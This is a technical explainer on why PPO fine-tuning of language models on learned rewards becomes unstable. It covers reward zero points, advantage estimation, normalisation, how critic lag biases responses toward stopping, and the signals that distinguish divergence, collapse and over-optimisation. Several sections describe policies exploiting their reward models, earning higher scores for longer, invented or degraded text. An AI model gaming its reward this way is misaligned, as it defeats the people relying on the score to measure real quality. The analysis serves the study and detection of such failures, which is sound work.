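# Instability of PPO in fine-tuning language models on learned rewards: reward normalisation, advantage normalisation and early stopping

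## How PPO trains a language model on a learned reward

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, something scores the result, and training makes the better-scored actions more likely. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced PPO and illustrated it on a continuous control problem. PPO came to language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgements of which of two answers is better and train a second network to predict those judgements. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that this network scores highly. PPO was for years the standard algorithm for this last step.

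Runs of that last step often fail. One suspected cause is that the mean and spread of the scores change while the model trains. The usual remedy is to normalise either the scores or a quantity that PPO derives from them. The effect of each choice depends on how the parts of PPO feed into one another.

### Four models

PPO fine-tuning of a language model uses four networks. The policy, $\pi_\theta$, is the language model being trained. It outputs a probability distribution over the next token (a word or piece of a word), given the prompt and the tokens so far. The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began. The reward model, $r(x,y)$, assigns a single score to a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The critic, $V$, predicts at each token position how much reward is still to come. PPO updates only the policy and the critic.

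In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) started the policy and the reference model from the same 7-billion-parameter fine-tuned model, and the critic from the reward model. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) started the critic the same way in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, an open reproduction of an early OpenAI project on summarising Reddit posts, because they said it improves the first updates to the policy. This probably helps less than it sounds, because a reward model learns to give a meaningful score only at the final token. In one response that Huang and colleagues print, the reward model's output is −4.87 at the first token and 0.65 at the last. A critic copied from it therefore starts by predicting about −5 when the eventual reward is about 0.65, and has to correct this error early in training.

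### A score with no natural zero

The reward model learns from pairs. For a prompt $x$, a person preferred response $y_w$ to response $y_l$, and the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of comparisons, takes the probability of that preference to be

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over the data:

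$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

If we add a number $c(x)$ that depends on the prompt but not on the response to every score, the loss doesn't change, because $c(x)$ cancels in the difference $r(x,y_w) + c(x) - r(x,y_l) - c(x)$. Scores of 2 and 1 give the first response a 73% chance of winning, and so do scores of 102 and 101. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states this as a proposition, and *A-IPO* (2025) describes it as a limit on what the data can identify, because Bradley-Terry rewards are determined only up to a baseline that depends on the prompt. More data doesn't remove this ambiguity. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that with enough comparisons the estimated reward converges to the true one, but only up to an additive constant.

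A difference of 1 between two scores means odds of about 2.7 to 1 that the higher-scoring answer is preferred, so the loss fixes the unit of the scale but not its zero. The loss also doesn't make scores comparable across prompts, so an answer that scores 3 on one prompt and an answer that scores 1 on another may be equally good.

To talk about where scores sit and how far they spread, take $N$ scores $r_1,\dots,r_N$. Their mean and standard deviation are

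$$\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(r_i-\mu)^2},$$

and normalising them means replacing each $r_i$ by $(r_i-\mu)/s$, which gives a set with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Scores of 1, 3 and 5 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Code and papers also call the operation whitening or z-scoring.

Huang and colleagues trained each of their reward models from four random seeds. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the average score on the validation data was 0.93, with a standard deviation of 2.39 between seeds. The spread of scores within a single model was only 1.36 and hardly changed from seed to seed (±0.21). The same recipe on the same data therefore produced reward models with roughly the same unit but quite different zero points.

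Developers therefore choose the reward model's zero point themselves. Following the original project, Huang and colleagues computed the mean score of the human-written reference summaries and adjusted a bias in the reward model's last layer so that this mean became 0. The zero point matters when the reward includes a fixed number. Their reproduction gives −1 to any response without an end-of-text token, because the reward model's score is undefined for such responses. This is a penalty only if ordinary responses score above −1. In one example from the same paper, a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model gives the fine-tuned model's readable summary −3.42, so a response to that prompt without an end-of-text token would have received a higher reward.

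### From a sampled response to token rewards

Each iteration begins with a batch of prompts (512 in the runs of Huang and colleagues). The policy generates a response to each prompt token by token, and the program stores the probability the policy assigned to each sampled token. The policy at this point is called $\pi_{\text{old}}$, because updates later in the iteration will change $\pi_\theta$. The reward model then computes one score for each prompt and its response, taken at the end-of-text token.

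Next comes the KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the reference model's token probabilities. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and PPO estimates it from the sampled tokens themselves. With a response of $T$ tokens, and $s_t$ for the prompt plus the tokens before position $t$, the reward at position $t$ is

$$r_t = -\beta \log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)} + \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } t=T,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

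The coefficient $\beta$ scales the penalty. At 0.05, the value Huang and colleagues used, the penalty subtracts one point from a response's score for every 20 units of summed log-ratio. When the policy makes a token less likely than the reference model does, that token's penalty is negative and adds a small amount to the score, although the KL divergence, which averages over everything the policy might sample, can never be negative. According to Zheng and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy from settling too early on one way of answering and keeps responses close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

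Nearly all the information about quality comes in the reward at the last token, and the rewards at earlier tokens contain only small KL terms. PPO therefore has to estimate which tokens contributed to that quality.

### Advantages

The return from position $t$ is the sum of the rewards from there to the end, $G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$. A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 shrinks later rewards, but Lambert reports that nearly all RLHF code sets it to 1, because the score is for the whole response and there is no principled reason to give some tokens' contributions less weight. The critic's output $V(s_t)$ is a prediction of $G_t$ made before the policy picks token $t$.

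The advantage of a token is an estimate of how much better it turned out than the critic expected. The simplest estimate looks one step ahead and is known as the temporal-difference error:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

with $V$ set to 0 after the final token. If the critic's prediction rises once the token is in place, the token looks good. This estimate has little noise, but it is only as accurate as the critic. The other extreme is $G_t - V(s_t)$, which waits for the actual outcome. It doesn't need an accurate critic in order to be right on average, but it is noisy, because everything that the policy happened to sample afterwards counts towards token $t$.

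Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), from *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), mixes the two. Write $\hat A_t^{(k)}$ for the estimate that uses $k$ real rewards and then falls back on the critic. It equals the sum of the first $k$ temporal-difference errors, $\delta_t + \gamma\delta_{t+1} + \cdots + \gamma^{k-1}\delta_{t+k-1}$, since the critic's intermediate predictions cancel. GAE averages these estimates over all $k$ with weights $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{k-1}$. The error $\delta_{t+l}$ appears in every estimate with $k>l$, those weights add up to $\lambda^l$, and so

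$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \hat A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\hat A_{t+1}.$$

Setting $\lambda=0$ gives the one-step estimate, and $\lambda=1$ gives the return minus the critic's prediction. Lambert gives 0.95 as a common default for language models. Even at 0.95, the weight on later prediction errors shrinks quickly with distance. In a 53-token summary, the limit that Huang and colleagues used, a prediction error at the last token contributes to the first token's advantage estimate with a weight of $0.95^{52}$, about 7%. The rest of the signal for early tokens depends on the critic having learned to anticipate the score.

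Here is a made-up response of three tokens, with $\beta=0.05$, $\gamma=1$, $\lambda=0.95$ and a score of 2.0 from the reward model. The recursion runs from the last row upwards.

| Token | Log-ratio to reference | Reward $r_t$ | Critic $V(s_t)$ | $\delta_t$ | Advantage $\hat A_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.02 | 1.0 | −0.02 + 1.2 − 1.0 = 0.18 | 0.18 + 0.95 × 0.738 = 0.881 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.01 | 1.2 | 0.01 + 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.31 | 0.31 + 0.95 × 0.45 = 0.738 |
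| 3 | 1.0 | 2.0 − 0.05 = 1.95 | 1.5 | 1.95 + 0 − 1.5 = 0.45 | 0.450 |

All three advantages are positive because the response did better than the critic predicted at every point.

Suppose a different reward model encodes the same preferences but gives every response a score 3 higher. The last reward becomes 4.95 and, with the critic unchanged, the advantages become 3.59, 3.59 and 3.45. The update would push the policy several times harder towards the same three tokens. If the critic's predictions also rise by 3, to 4.0, 4.2 and 4.5, the temporal-difference errors return to 0.18, 0.31 and 0.45, and the advantages return to their original values. The reward model's arbitrary zero point is therefore harmless to the extent that the critic has adjusted to it.

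### The update

The policy should now make tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative ones less likely. Sampling is expensive, so PPO usually makes several passes over the same batch (four in the settings of Huang and colleagues). After the first gradient step the data come from a slightly outdated policy. The importance ratio corrects for this:

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)}.$$

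It equals 1 at the first step and drifts from there. Maximising $\rho_t\hat A_t$ on its own would reward ever larger changes, so PPO maximises a clipped version, averaged over tokens:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big].$$

The clip function limits its argument to the stated interval, and $\varepsilon$ is commonly 0.2. If the first token of the example had a probability of 0.20 at sampling and has 0.25 after some steps, the ratio is 1.25. The unclipped term is 1.25 × 0.881 = 1.10 and the clipped term is 1.2 × 0.881 = 1.06. The minimum is the clipped term, which no longer depends on $\theta$, so this token contributes no further gradient. With an advantage of −0.881, the terms would be −1.10 and −1.06. The minimum would be the unclipped term, and training would keep pushing the probability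 back down. The gradient vanishes only where the ratio has left the interval in the direction that the advantage favours. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* describes the resulting objective as a pessimistic bound on the unclipped one.

Clipping has two limits that matter for stability. It removes the incentive for a token's ratio to leave the interval, but the ratio can still leave because all tokens share the same weights, so updates for other tokens can change it. Clipping also has no effect on the first step after sampling, when every ratio is 1. Lambert notes that many language-model runs take only one step per batch, which leaves the KL penalty as the main restraint. Training for Tülu 3, an openly documented family of models, used four passes over each batch for the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions, but only one for the 405-billion-parameter version, to keep training stable.

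The critic learns alongside the policy, by minimising its squared error against a target return:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{critic}} = \mathbb{E}_t\big[(V(s_t) - \hat R_t)^2\big].$$

Zheng and colleagues use the observed return for $\hat R_t$. Lambert's GAE code uses $\hat A_t + V(s_t)$, with both terms fixed at their values before the update. In the example, this gives targets of 1.88, 1.94 and 1.95. After the last pass, the program discards the batch, the updated policy becomes the new $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and sampling starts again.

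### Where normalisation can enter

Zheng and colleagues single out two quantities that developers rescale to try to make training steadier. One is the reward, and the other is the advantage, which is calculated from the reward and the critic's value estimates.

According to *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025), most open-source PPO implementations normalise the reward by z-scoring the response's score, then subtract the KL penalty, and then compute advantages and critic targets. In moving-average reward normalisation, the mean and standard deviation come from past batches. With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, the example's score of 2.0 would become 0.5, and the critic would have to learn to predict returns on that new scale. *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) describes a resulting problem with reusing a trained critic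 for text generation. The critic's values include the scaling factor from training, so it is wrong to add them to raw rewards.

Some code instead rescales the token rewards after subtracting the KL penalty. The order matters because halving only the score doubles the penalty's weight relative to the score, as doubling $\beta$ would. Dividing the token rewards by a common factor after the subtraction preserves that balance. Subtracting their mean takes the same amount from every token, so it changes the total reward of a longer response relative to a shorter one. The optional reward whitening that Huang and colleagues describe divides by the standard deviation and keeps the mean.

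Batch advantage normalisation comes after the critic has done its work. *REINFORCE++* (2025), which applies it in an algorithm without a critic, writes it as

$$\hat A_t^{\text{norm}} = \frac{\hat A_t - \operatorname{mean}(\hat A)}{\operatorname{std}(\hat A) + \epsilon},$$

where the mean and standard deviation run over the current batch and $\epsilon$ here is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Huang and colleagues list it as a regular step of their PPO, with the mean subtracted this time. Lambert's sample code marks it as optional but stabilising. TRL, a widely used open-source library, also applies it, and *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) reports the library's claim that it is important. A run can use both normalisations at once.

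If the three-token response were the entire batch, normalisation would change its advantages from 0.881, 0.738 and 0.450 to 1.07, 0.27 and −1.34. Training would then make the last token less likely, even though it did better than the critic expected. Real batches hold thousands of tokens from many responses, so any one of them affects the mean far less, but the sign of a normalised advantage always depends on the rest of the batch. The critic's targets remain 1.88, 1.94 and 1.95, in the reward model's units.

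## Recognising a run that is failing

People who say a PPO run "collapsed" or "crashed" may mean any of three things. In numerical divergence, the losses, importance ratios or KL divergence grow without bound. In collapse, the policy starts producing degenerate or near-identical outputs, and the reward may rise or fall. In over-optimisation, the reward model's score keeps rising while people judge the outputs to be getting worse.

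Divergence appears in the numbers inside the update, collapse in the text that the policy writes, and over-optimisation in the gap between the score and people's judgement of the text. One run can therefore show two or all three of these failures. The distinction matters because normalisation doesn't help equally with each. It can shrink an update that is too large, but if a reward model gives its highest scores to long, made-up answers, those answers still score highest after we subtract a mean and divide by a standard deviation. Rescaling can slow over-optimisation only indirectly, for instance by giving the KL penalty more weight relative to the score.

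### Reading the logs

The importance ratio starts again from 1 with every new batch, whereas changes relative to the reference model add up over the whole run. A plot of the ratio can therefore stay flat while the policy moves far from where it started. For example, the PPO runs of Huang and colleagues sampled a million responses over about 1,950 iterations. If each iteration raised the log-probability of every token in a typical summary by 0.0005, the ratios would average about 1.0005, far inside the clipping interval of 0.8 to 1.2. By the end of the run, however, the log-ratio to the reference model would be almost 1 per token, or about 52 for a 53-token summary.

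Ratios that leave the clipping interval can cause divergence, because clipping does not limit how low the objective can go when the advantage is negative. For example, a token with an advantage of −1 might rise in probability from 0.001 at sampling to 0.5 a few gradient steps later, as a side effect of updates for other tokens. Its ratio is then 500, its term in the objective is −500, and PPO multiplies the gradient of its log-probability by 500 instead of 1. A few such tokens can dominate the batch and cause a jump in the gradient norm (the overall size of the gradient).

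A rising critic loss is harder to interpret because it can be a result of the policy's collapse or come before it. If a policy that used to earn returns of about 2 suddenly starts refusing requests and earns −3, a critic that still predicts 2 has a squared error of 25. If the loss rises first, the critic's bad predictions produce bad advantages, which may help cause the collapse. Only the order of events in the log can distinguish the two cases, and it is weak evidence.

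Perplexity measures how uncertain the policy is about its own text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)\Big).$$

A perplexity of 4 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among four equally likely tokens at each position. A policy that repeats one template has a perplexity close to 1. Some teams log entropy instead, which averages over all the tokens the policy could have chosen rather than using only the one it sampled.

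| Signal | Numerical divergence | Collapse | Over-optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Erratic, then usually falling | Sudden drop, or a rise if the repeated pattern scores well | Keeps rising |
| KL to the reference model | Jumps and does not come back | Rises as outputs narrow | Climbs, often steadily |
| Importance ratio | Far outside the clipping interval | Can stay near 1 | Can stay near 1 |
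| Critic loss | Grows without bound | May rise before or together with a drop in reward | Can look converged |
| Gradient norm | Spikes | May look normal until late | May look normal throughout |
| Response length | No fixed direction | Abrupt change, often shorter | Longer if the reward model favours length |
| Perplexity or entropy | Erratic | Low for a repeated template, sometimes erratic | Falls as the policy settles on high-scoring patterns |
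| Spread of rewards | Erratic | Narrows across attempts at the same task | Can grow a long tail |
| Sampled text | Garbled | Refusals, cut-off sentences, one template | Text that the reward model overrates |

The entries for divergence follow mostly from PPO's formulas, because published accounts of failed runs seldom include importance ratios. Most of the other entries are based on at least one documented case.

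### Higher scores for worse text

Zheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with plain PPO on 20,000 prompts about helpfulness and 8,000 about harmlessness. The training loss converged smoothly and the reward rose, but both people and GPT-4 judged that the responses got worse. Three other measurements changed markedly: the responses grew longer, their perplexity fell, and the KL divergence from the reference model shifted. Zheng and colleagues recommend watching these three because they found them more informative than the reward and the losses.

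The reward model probably explains the lengthening. In the Chinese test pairs on which the model and the human annotators disagreed most, the response with the higher score was notably longer and tended to contain invented facts. Training on such scores would encourage longer responses. But longer responses don't prove that a run is failing, because every PPO variant the team tried later, including the stable ones, showed similar changes in length and perplexity early in training. These changes are alarming when they continue while independent judgements stop improving.

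Zheng and colleagues call this failure "pattern collapse" and attribute it to over-optimisation, so both terms apply to their run. The policy had settled on particular patterns that earned unusually high scores. On a sample of validation prompts, the distribution of scores hardly changed while training was stable, but it grew a long tail after the collapse. The reward's spread therefore apparently changed as a result of the collapse, whereas changes in the reward's mean and spread are suspected of causing failures.

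Two of the four 1-billion-parameter runs of Huang and colleagues were more extreme, with KL divergence from the reference model reaching about 50 and 85. No summary could exceed 53 tokens, so a typical token was at least 2.6 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model in the milder run, and about 5 times as likely in the other. With $\beta=0.05$, the KL penalty lowered their rewards by about 2.5 and 4.3 points. Their total reward after the penalty was still higher than in the other runs, so PPO had succeeded in optimising its objective. But GPT-3.5, as the judge, preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy. Their samples contain words run together without spaces, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia".

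The 20% figure probably overstates the damage PPO did. On pairs of summaries from the preference data, the 1-billion-parameter reward model agreed with GPT-3.5 only about 40% of the time, which is worse than chance. The 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter reward models agreed with it 73% and 77% of the time. The low preference rate may therefore be partly due to a reward model that already disagreed with GPT-3.5 before PPO began. The missing spaces show that something almost certainly went wrong during training as well. Each seed had its own reward model, so the difference between these two runs and the other two could come from the reward models or from PPO itself.

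Neither failure would have been visible without a judgement from outside the training loop. Over-optimisation is hard to detect in practice because the learned reward, which the program logs at every step, no longer measures the quality of the responses. Reading a few random responses at regular intervals is a quick partial substitute for outside judgement, and would have been enough to catch the missing spaces.

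### Abrupt collapse

A collapse that lowers the reward is much easier to notice. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, trained OpenLLaMA-3B on helpfulness and harmlessness data. To stabilise training, they first fine-tuned the policy on the preferred responses for one epoch and included a KL penalty, but some runs still failed. In those runs, the policy suddenly began refusing to answer or stopping mid-sentence, the average response became shorter, and the reward dropped sharply and did not recover.

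Responses became shorter in this run, whereas they became longer in the run of Zheng and colleagues. An alarm triggered only by growing responses would have missed this failure, so it makes more sense to watch for abrupt changes in either direction.

Lin and colleagues found in their logs that the critic loss rose considerably before or at the same time as the collapse. They tried higher, lower and changing learning rates for the critic, but saw no significant improvement in stability or final reward. That counts somewhat against the critic's learning rate as the cause, though the critic could still be wrong for other reasons. In a wider search over settings, with more than 20 runs, the policy collapsed before reaching its best reward whenever the KL coefficient was below 0.05. A weak KL penalty makes it easier for the policy to produce text on which both the reward model and the critic are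 unreliable, but it doesn't by itself explain why the failure is sudden.

Similar failures occur without any reward model. *LMRL Gym* (2023), a set of games and dialogue tasks in which a language model acts over many turns, reports PPO runs whose performance rose briefly and then collapsed. This happened mainly in a maze task, with a small GPT-2 model as the policy. The authors say they don't know why. The same implementation won 88.4% of its chess endgames, which makes a general programming error less likely, although the settings differed between tasks.

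The maze gives a reward of −1 for every move that doesn't reach the goal, and an attempt ends after 100 moves. There is no learned reward model that could drift or have flaws for the policy to exploit, so the collapse here shows that PPO can fail without one. The mean and spread of returns still change during training, because a policy that wanders until the limit gets about −100 while one that reaches the goal in ten moves gets about −10. Collapse might therefore still depend on those changes.

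### Shrinking answers in long reasoning

Since 2025, many reports of failing PPO runs have come from tasks whose answers a program can check. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B on competition mathematics, after it had already learned to write a long chain of reasoning before answering. A rule gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one. The team set the KL coefficient to 0, arguing that a policy can't exploit such a rule the way it can exploit a reward model.

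The responses became much shorter as soon as training began, and accuracy on validation problems fell at the same time. On problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the PPO policy ended with an average accuracy of 5.6% with room for about 8,000 tokens. With the corrections that Yuan and colleagues propose, PPO reached 41.9%. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops the critic and normalises rewards among several responses to the same prompt, reached 35.8%.

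This shortening can't come from a reward that favours brevity, since the rule scored only the final answer. Yuan and colleagues therefore examined the advantages and traced the problem to the critic, which they had initialised from a reward model. When they instead trained the critic in advance on responses from a frozen policy, the shortening disappeared.

The timing of the decline also helps identify its cause. In the runs of Lin and colleagues and in the maze, performance improved before it broke down, so the cause must have built up during training or arisen only when the policy reached some new kind of text. In the mathematics runs, performance declined from the start, which suggests that something was already wrong at the first update. The reward in those runs could only be 1 or −1, so its standard deviation across responses could never exceed 1, and a runaway reward scale is unlikely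 to have caused the collapse.

### Warnings and late gradient spikes

Some failing runs show signs of trouble before the average reward falls. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters to play three simple games, using both PPO and GRPO. The policies improved early, but most later collapsed. They gave varied reasons for their moves at first but later repeated fixed phrases, a state the paper calls an "Echo Trap".

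The standard deviation of the reward across repeated attempts at the same task sometimes fell before the average reward did. In the Frozen Lake game under PPO, it fell sharply at step 40, and the average reward collapsed at step 90. In Bandit, a game of choosing between two uncertain options, the standard deviation reached its lowest point at about step 70, the reward peaked at step 120, and the gradient norm began to spike at step 170. In Sokoban, a game of pushing boxes, the standard deviation and the average reward collapsed together near step 10, so the standard deviation gave no early warning.

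A narrow spread of rewards can also mean that a policy solves the task on every attempt, and the early fall in Frozen Lake came while performance was close to its best. Reading the sampled text can distinguish success from collapse. Wang and colleagues found that entropy declined steadily in a healthy run, whereas fast increases or erratic changes often accompanied degraded reasoning. A low or high entropy value alone therefore doesn't show whether a policy has collapsed or is healthy.

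The gradient spikes came late in all three games, and recovery after them was unlikely. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Turn-Level Importance Sampling* (2025) describes a similar order of events in a failed PPO run of Qwen2.5-7B on a multi-turn search task. Between steps 250 and 300, the critic's advantages became highly variable and the share of valid actions collapsed. The gradient norm then exploded and the success rate fell. The policy had already stopped producing usable actions by then, but the last steps alone would have suggested a numerical divergence. A failed run therefore has to be classified by the first signal that changed. The paper also attributes the failure to errors in the critic, but the order of events in one run is weak evidence for that.

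### Which failures reach print

Researchers who publish a failed PPO run are often proposing an alternative. Zheng and colleagues, Yuan and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues all present modified algorithms that do better than the one that failed. The failures can still be real, but a team has less reason to tune a baseline carefully than to tune its own method, and a badly tuned baseline fails more often. Teams that just want a good policy have the opposite incentive. Lin and colleagues ran their final PPO settings with three seeds and kept the best models, which was sensible for their purpose but leaves no record of how often those settings failed. Huang and colleagues are unusual in releasing all their seeds, including the failures, but their failure rate is based on only four runs per model size.

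How stable PPO appears also depends on the algorithm it is compared with. *Turn-PPO* (2025) compares it with GRPO on online shopping and Sokoban, and marks some failed runs "Crash" in its results table. GRPO's training collapsed in these experiments, while ordinary token-level PPO generally stayed stable. Wang and colleagues likewise found that PPO collapsed later than GRPO and performed better in Bandit and Sokoban, but they found the reverse in Frozen Lake. They suspect that Frozen Lake's randomness makes returns hard for a critic to predict. Published cases show that PPO can fail in all these ways, but not how often it does so or whether it fails more often than its competitors in general.

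The evidence on causes is weaker still. *Turn-PPO* suggests, as a hypothesis, that the GRPO collapses come from a mismatch between the model's learned style of reasoning and the task. Yuan and colleagues provide much stronger evidence, because they changed the critic's initialisation and the symptom went away. But they tested this on long mathematical reasoning with a rule-based reward. Zheng and colleagues, who trained a chat policy on learned rewards, found that the critic's initialisation affected numerical stability early in training but made little difference to whether PPO converged.

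## Why shifts in the reward's mean and variance destabilise PPO

Changes in the mean or spread of the rewards during training are thought to destabilise PPO because the critic and the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) are still adjusted to the old values. PPO would then compute wrong advantages or take steps of the wrong size, and the policy would get worse. PPO's formulas are enough to derive most of this argument, including roughly how large and how sudden a shift has to be before it matters.

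### Where the shifts come from

The most common source of shifts in the reward is successful training. Huang and colleagues show two Reddit posts with a 1-billion-parameter model's summaries from before and after PPO, scored by their 6.9-billion-parameter reward model. The score rose from −3.42 to 2.87 on one post and from −3.99 to 1.33 on the other. Both rises exceed 5 points, while this reward model's scores on the validation data have a standard deviation of only 1.9. These two examples may not be typical, though. In *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) report that PPO raised the mean reward on a dialogue task only from −1.20 to −0.61.

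A policy can also find outputs with extreme scores, as in the run by Zheng and colleagues in which the rewards developed a long tail. On ordinary text, scores stay within a limited range. For each of the three model sizes Huang and colleagues trained, the highest validation score was about 3.7 standard deviations above the mean. A policy trained with PPO to find high scores may leave that range.

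Exploitation can also narrow the spread. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used a reward model that compares each response with a reference answer and outputs a number between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means equally good. About 90% of the five million new prompts they collected received scores above 0.5. The team read the high-scoring responses and found that many were worse than the references, and that higher scores went with worse exploitation. The mean can't rise far on such a scale, but as scores approach 1, their spread shrinks.

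The mix of prompts matters because a reward model's zero point can differ from prompt to prompt. Shen and colleagues found that scores were distributed differently across task domains, so they normalised them within each domain before using them to select prompts. They also changed the mix during training, starting with only coding prompts, then gradually adding mathematics, and finally using prompts from all domains. Suppose coding responses score 1 on average and chat responses 4, each with a standard deviation of 1. Going from coding alone to an even mix raises the overall mean from 1 to 2.5 and the standard deviation from 1 to 1.8, although the policy hasn't changed. Random variation between batches is much smaller if the mix stays fixed. The mean of 512 responses from the even mix would typically differ from 2.5 by about 0.08, though the mean of 8 responses would differ by about 0.64.

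Finally, developers may replace the reward model. Huang and colleagues report statistics for their reward models that give an idea of the effect. The ± figures are standard deviations across four random seeds.

| Reward model | Mean score | Standard deviation within one model | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 2.11 ± 0.94 | 1.66 ± 0.09 | −5.46 ± 1.75 | 8.27 ± 0.99 |
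| 2.8 billion | 0.93 ± 2.39 | 1.36 ± 0.21 | −5.04 ± 2.55 | 5.96 ± 2.45 |
| 6.9 billion | 4.78 ± 1.55 | 1.91 ± 0.08 | −3.02 ± 1.42 | 11.75 ± 2.20 |

The paper doesn't specify whether these statistics come from before or after the team centred the scores on the reference summaries, but they probably come from before. For the two posts above, the 6.9-billion-parameter model scores the reference summaries at −1.66 and 1.34, as one would expect after centring, and it scores the fine-tuned model's summaries below −3. The validation summaries come from many different policies, and it would be odd if they averaged 4.78 on the same scale.

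If so, replacing one 2.8-billion-parameter reward model with another trained from a different seed would typically move the mean by about 3.4 points, or 2.5 times the spread within one model. Going from the 1-billion-parameter model to the 6.9-billion-parameter one would raise the mean by 2.7 points but the spread by only 15%. A new reward model therefore mainly shifts the mean, and centring removes most of that shift before PPO begins. This source of shift matters only when developers retrain the reward model partway through training and continue from the same policy and critic.

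### A higher mean adds noise

A constant added to every reward doesn't change the policy's gradient on average. Take the simplest policy-gradient update, which weights the gradient of each response's log-probability by its reward. A constant $c$ adds the term

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[c\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = c\sum_y \nabla\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = c\,\nabla\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = c\,\nabla 1 = 0,$$

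because the probabilities always sum to 1. The constant may differ between prompts, since the sum runs over responses to a single prompt. In PPO, the cancellation is exact only for the first gradient step after sampling. At later steps, clipping removes some tokens' contributions and not others, so the constant's contributions no longer sum to exactly zero.

Adding a constant to the reward does change the noise in the gradient estimate. Suppose a policy chooses between two responses, A and B, with equal probability, and its only parameter is the log-odds of A. The gradient of the log-probability is then 0.5 when the policy samples A and −0.5 when it samples B. A earns a reward of 1 and B earns 0.

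| Weight on A and B | Gradient if A is the sample | Gradient if B is the sample | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Rewards 11 and 10 | 5.5 | −5 | 0.25 | 5.25 |
| Rewards minus an exact prediction of their mean | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

With 10 added to both rewards, the mean gradient is still 0.25 towards A, but a single sample of B gives a gradient towards B that is 20 times as large. The standard deviation of the single-sample gradient is 21 times as large as before, so averaging the noise down to its original level would take 441 times as many samples.

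Subtracting the exact expected reward removes all the noise here. In a real run some noise always remains, because different responses to the same prompt differ in more than whether they beat the average. But, as in the earlier three-token example, a critic that has adjusted to the shift removes everything the constant added, so a higher mean is a problem only until the critic learns it.

### When the critic lags behind

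Suppose that rewards have risen and the critic still predicts the old level, so that it underestimates the return by $b$ at every position. With $\gamma=1$, each temporal-difference error contains the difference $V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, in which the two mistakes cancel. The exception is the last token. The value after it is always 0, so only $V(s_T)$ is wrong and $\delta_T$ is too high by $b$. Generalised advantage estimation carries this error back with a factor of $\lambda$ per token:

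$$\text{error in } \hat A_t = \lambda^{T-t}\,b.$$

With $b=2$, $\lambda=0.95$ and a response of $T=100$ tokens, the last token's advantage is 2 too high. The error is 1.20 ten tokens earlier, about 0.72 twenty tokens earlier, 0.15 fifty tokens earlier, and about 0.01 at the first token.

This error does systematic harm because its size depends on how many tokens are left, which the policy's choice of token affects. If the error were the same for every token the policy could choose at a given position, it would cancel on average for the same reason that $c$ did. If the policy picks the end-of-text token, no tokens are left and the error is 2. If it continues and finishes twenty tokens later, the error at the same position is 0.72. Stopping therefore looks 1.28 points better than continuing, even if the two responses are equally good. In general, the bias in favour of stopping is $b(1-\lambda^k)$,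 where $k$ is the number of further tokens the policy would have written. The bias is 0.45 for five more tokens and almost 2 for a hundred.

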